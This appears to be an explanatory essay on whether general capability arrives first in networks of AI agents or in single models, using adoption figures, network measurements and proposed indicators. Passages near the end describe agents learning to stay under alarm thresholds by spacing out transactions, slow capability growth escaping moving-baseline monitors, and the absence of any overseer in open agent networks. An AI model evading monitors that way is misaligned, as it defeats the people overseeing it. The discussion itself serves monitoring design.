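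An observer has to know which model each agent runs on before using the shape of a network to tell the two paths apart. If ten agents all deal with one coordinator and never contact one another, the network is a star with 10 of 55 possible links. That star appears when a strong generalist calls ten simple helpers, and also when a simple router directs ten strong specialists. Dense clusters are ambiguous too, because ten copies of one model on a shared forum form one, and ten different specialists might also form one.

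### How businesses spread their work across models

If AI is taking the collective path, businesses would increasingly combine models from several makers in one job. They appear to be doing so already. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* analyses records from more than a thousand customers of the company, which sells monitoring software for computer systems. It reports that more than 70% of them use three or more models, and that the share using more than six has nearly doubled. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of chief information officers surveyed at large companies were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% the year before. The survey comes from the venture capital firm a16z, whose own account, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, reports that 78% of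 the companies use OpenAI's models in production and 44% use Anthropic's.

These figures count all the models an organization uses, even if they don't work together. A bank that uses one model to answer customers and another to write code would count as using two. Some of the variety also comes from organizations that still use older models. In March 2026, 22% of Datadog's customers still used GPT-4o and 19% used Claude Sonnet 4.5, about as many as used the newer models from the same makers.

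Datadog's figures on single requests are more useful. Among requests to agent applications, 59% led to only one service call and 18% led to three or more, and Datadog describes most agents as "largely monolithic" on that basis. The company earns money by monitoring complicated systems, so it has no obvious reason to make agents look simple. Because its customers adopt new cloud services earlier than most firms, agents elsewhere may well be simpler still.

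Another source of usage data is OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models through one connection. *State of AI* (2026) studies 100 trillion tokens of its traffic across more than 300 models. The study contains no text from the requests, and the platform's prices and choice of models influence what people use. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses a larger set of 380 trillion tokens, from January 2024 to April 2026, and estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the tokens that AI models process worldwide.

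OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so combinations should be more common there than elsewhere. The share of applications that used at least two models fell from 38.3% in January 2025 to 35.8% in April 2026, while the share of API keys (codes that identify a developer's program) used with at least two models rose from 48.7% to 51.8%. These small, opposite changes are little evidence of a trend. At most 35.8% of applications could have combined models from different makers through OpenRouter in April 2026, though some may have called other models directly.

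In the same data, 70% of accounts use at least two "providers", meaning companies that run models on their servers. Several providers may offer the same model, so this figure doesn't show how many accounts use models from different makers. Only 60% of accounts use two or more models, so some must get a single model from several providers.

Borri and colleagues also measure how concentrated the market is. They square each maker's percentage share and add up the squares, so a maker with the whole market scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the result gives the number of equal-sized makers that would produce the same concentration:

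| Measure | Start of the data | Latest | Equal-sized makers, start | Equal-sized makers, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1,509 | 1,117 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Dollars | 1,996 | 3,436 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Usage spread out among model makers while spending became more concentrated. By April 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 48% of tokens but accounted for only 15% of spending. This fits the economic argument that businesses will use cheap models when they are good enough. But most of these cheap models are general rather than specialized, and the concentration of spending suggests that customers still pay a few makers for the hardest work.

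### What real agent networks look like

A researcher who maps a network draws a point for each agent and a link between agents that have been in contact. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) defines the usual measures. Density is the share of possible pairs that are linked. Clustering, C, measures how often two contacts of the same agent are also in contact with each other. Path length, L, is the average number of links between two agents. The small-world coefficient compares the network with random ones that have the same number of agents and links:

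σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

A value above 1 means that agents form tight groups but can still reach the rest of the network in a few steps. The result depends on what counts as contact. In that study, reading another agent's message counted as contact, so a post with a hundred readers created a hundred links.

*Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) maps 626 agents on a network called Pilot Protocol. Its average clustering is 0.373, about 47 times what a random network of that size and density would have. The largest connected group has 412 agents, and the other 34% are outside it. The study also gives a second clustering measure, transitivity, as 0.384, from 5,061 triangles and 13,168 open triples (an agent linked to two others that are not linked to each other). The usual formula counts every triangle three times, once for each corner:

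3 × 5,061 / (3 × 5,061 + 13,168) ≈ 0.54

A monitor that compared the published 0.384 with another network's 0.54 would find a difference that doesn't exist.

These tight groups look like the "intelligence cores" that Tomašev and colleagues describe. But the study used metadata, which records who connected with whom but not what they exchanged, so nobody can tell from it whether a group solved anything.

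Moltbook, the social network for agents, is much larger and sparser. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found 209,504 one-way links among 22,021 agents, which is 0.043% of the possible links. The average path length was only 2.39, because a few highly active agents connected most of the others. Most interaction was one-way, with little conversation.

Daily figures show how unstable such measurements are. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) gives them for late January and early February 2026:

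| Day | Active accounts | Comments | Share of links returned | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 609 | 3,040 | 0.71% | 0.0054 |
| 2 February | 5,780 | 41,518 | 0.86% | 0.0010 |
| 3 February | 1,738 | 6,112 | 0.05% | 0.0013 |
| 6 February | 2,287 | 14,668 | 1.42% | 0.0013 |

The share of links that agents returned rose 28-fold in three days. Density is also misleading. It fell by about four-fifths between 30 January and 2 February, while the number of other accounts that the average account commented on rose from about 3.3 (0.0054 × 608) to about 5.8 (0.0010 × 5,779). Density fell only because the number of possible pairs grew faster than the number of links.

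Maps of pairs also miss what happens when three or more agents work together. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) argues that agent societies are limited by the structure of their interactions, not by the ability of individual agents. It cites research from 2010 in which the performance of human groups was almost unrelated to their members' average IQ, and depended on how equally members took turns and how well they read one another. If agents are similar, a network could become much more capable without better models, which would favour the collective path. The analogy is limited, though, because every member of those groups was a generally intelligent person.

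A better approach is to test the network directly. *Superminds Test* (2026) used probing agents to examine what the agents on Moltbook could do collectively. Moltbook had more than two million accounts by then, and the researchers chose it partly because it records every interaction. Its agents all run on the same harness, OpenClaw, so they are less varied than one might expect of such a large group, whatever models they use.

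### Counting the agents that strangers can use

Traffic between agents with different owners would be good evidence about the collective path, but nobody publishes it. The closest available figure is a count of publicly advertised agents. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for A2A agent cards, which are files that list an agent's skills, and collected 310.

The rate is 310 / 36.1 million, or 8.6 cards per million domains, which is about one domain in 116,000. If the domains are treated as a sample of the whole web, chance would make a count of this size vary by roughly its square root, so the 95% margin is

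1.96 × √310 ≈ 35

That gives between 275 and 345 cards, or 7.6 to 9.6 per million. A second scan of the same size would have to find about 360 cards before anyone could confidently say the number had grown.

The larger uncertainty is how many cards the scan missed, since companies may keep them behind a login or in a private registry. If an observer had decided beforehand that cards on one domain in a thousand would be a sign of an open economy of agents, the threshold would be 36,100 cards. The true number would be 3,100 if the scan had found only one card in ten, and 31,000 if it had found only one in a hundred, which is still below the threshold.

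In 2026, very few agents on the public web offered their services to strangers through A2A. This finding is fairly secure, because the margin of error is far too small to change it. It doesn't cover private networks, where a company's agents may regularly deal with its suppliers' agents.

If the count rises, some of the increase may come from manipulated cards. *We Have All the Cards* lists ten ways to manipulate a card, including misrepresenting what the agent can do. Its best automatic checker caught 97.0% of the attacks planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones, so a monitor could remove most fakes without losing many harmless cards. But even an accurate card shows only that an agent is available. A count of completed, paid jobs between agents with different owners would be much better evidence.

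### Seven indicators

Another possible sign is how much of their training effort laboratories devote to cooperation between agents, but public evidence on this is thin. Borri and colleagues list nearly 70 model releases between March 2024 and March 2026, with a one-line note on each. Only two notes mention teams or swarms of agents, both from the winter of 2025–26. Such short notes are weak evidence of how companies trained their models, but no laboratory publishes the share of computing it devotes to cooperation.

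The table below shows which results on each indicator would point to each path. The thresholds are judgements, and an observer should set them before collecting the data.

| What to measure | Favours the collective path | Favours the single model | Latest value | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of a mixed system over the best single model at an equal budget, and how long it lasts | Leads in most domains that last a year or more | Leads that the next general model erases | No equal-budget figure. On ARC-AGI-2, a single model overtook a costlier mixed system within about two months | Where single models score near 100%, a mixed system has no room to lead |
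| Points lost when a weaker coordinator replaces a strong one | Few, even if the coordinator's abilities are narrow | Many | On GAIA, 23 points with an untrained 8B model and 11.5 after training (Ruan and colleagues) | The small coordinators were general models too |
| Mixed team against copies of one model at equal cost | Specialists win on jobs that combine fields | Copies do as well | Mixed pairs of general models led by about 8 points on two of five benchmarks, at lower cost | Picking the best pair afterwards exaggerates the lead |
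| Share of applications that combine several makers' models | Rises, with the models working on the same jobs | Stays flat or falls | At most 35.8% on OpenRouter, April 2026 (Borri and colleagues) | Firms keep old models and backups |
| Spread of spending among model makers | Spending reaches many specialist makers | A few frontier makers take most of it | Like 2.9 equal makers, down from 5.0 (Borri and colleagues) | A price change can shift it when usage hasn't changed |
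| Work that agents do for other owners' agents | Many paid jobs that the buyer's own model could not do | Mostly calls to tools and databases | No job counts; 310 public agent cards (*We Have All the Cards*) | Private networks are invisible |
| Training effort that goes into cooperation | Grows, with partners from other makers | Goes to stronger single models or to copies of one model | No published share | Training in groups may also improve the model when it works alone |

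The first three rows measure ability, and the other four measure adoption. If they conflict, the first three should count for more. Agents from thousands of firms could trade billions of jobs a day, but if the best individual model could do every one of those jobs at a similar cost, that trade would not be evidence that general ability appeared in the network first. Conversely, one company could privately assemble specialists that beat every individual model in most domains for two years, and the adoption figures would barely change.

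The coordinator test needs similar care. A large loss shows that the team depends on a capable coordinator, but the coordinator may still be far from generally intelligent. It clearly favours the single model only if the coordinator can also do most of the workers' jobs when given their tools. A small loss may only mean that a strong worker did the whole job.

Indicators can also become unreliable once people act on them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that advanced agents may learn to stay just under a fixed alarm threshold, for example by spacing out their transactions. They recommend that monitors change their measures and keep some of them secret, as financial auditors do. Companies can also distort the figures. If investors rewarded "multi-agent" products, a company could split one assistant into five named agents that all ran on the same model.

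### An arrival without a date

Tomašev and colleagues allow for general AI arriving either gradually or suddenly, and some theory supports a sudden arrival. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models the start of coordination among agents as a phase change, like a liquid freezing, after which roles and the rewards from coordination sustain each other. In this model, crude agents can maintain a pair of roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, but not an organization. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions* cites a proof that behaviour spreading through groups of three or more can take off abruptly and persist after the conditions that started it have gone.

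A sudden change would be fairly easy to see. The performance ratio between the best coalition and the best single model would jump within weeks in several domains at once, probably just after someone released a new orchestrator, even though the models themselves had not changed.

A gradual change would not clearly show which path came first, and the answer could depend on the threshold an examiner set for general AI. Suppose a network scores 60 on a broad set of tasks and gains 5 points a quarter, while the best single model scores 55 and gains 6. At those rates, the network would reach 80 first, but the single model would reach 90 first.

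| Score that counts as general | Network reaches it | Single model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Month 6 | Month 7.5 |
| 80 | Month 12 | Month 12.5 |
| 90 | Month 18 | Month 17.5 |

The network comes first if the line is at 70 or 80, and the single model comes first if it is at 90. Measurement error makes the order even harder to establish. The uncertainty in a date is the uncertainty in the score divided by the rate of growth. If each score has a margin of 3 points, the network's date is uncertain by 3 / 5 of a quarter, or 1.8 months, and the single model's by 3 / 6, or 1.5 months. The gap between the two dates therefore has a margin of about √(1.8² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.3 months, which is larger than any gap in the table. With data like these, a two-month lead could not be distinguished from a tie, but a one-year lead could.

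Slow growth can also escape automatic alarms. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adapts a method from factories, where a chart shows when a process leaves its normal range. Agents' behaviour drifts as they interact, so a fixed baseline soon becomes useless. But a baseline that moves with the agents can miss gradual change. Suppose a group's ability grows by 1% a week, and an alarm sounds when its ability is 10% above the average of the previous four weeks. The alarm would never sound, although the group would be 68% more capable after a year. A monitor would need both a moving baseline, to catch jumps, and a fixed set of tasks, repeated every few months, to catch slow growth.

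Someone must also be able to run the monitor. Inside one company's platform, the operator can see every message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in an open environment no platform sits between the participants, so by default nobody can watch the whole network. Organizations could voluntarily pool their records, or estimate activity across the network from the parts they can see, but these methods are at an early stage.

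It would be easier to date the arrival of general capability in a single model than in a network of agents. A laboratory can save a model and test it again years later, so historians could establish fairly precisely when one first became generally capable. Nobody can reassemble last year's market of agents, because its members will have changed models, prices and permissions, or shut down. Proof that a network came first would therefore have to come from tests that someone ran at the time.
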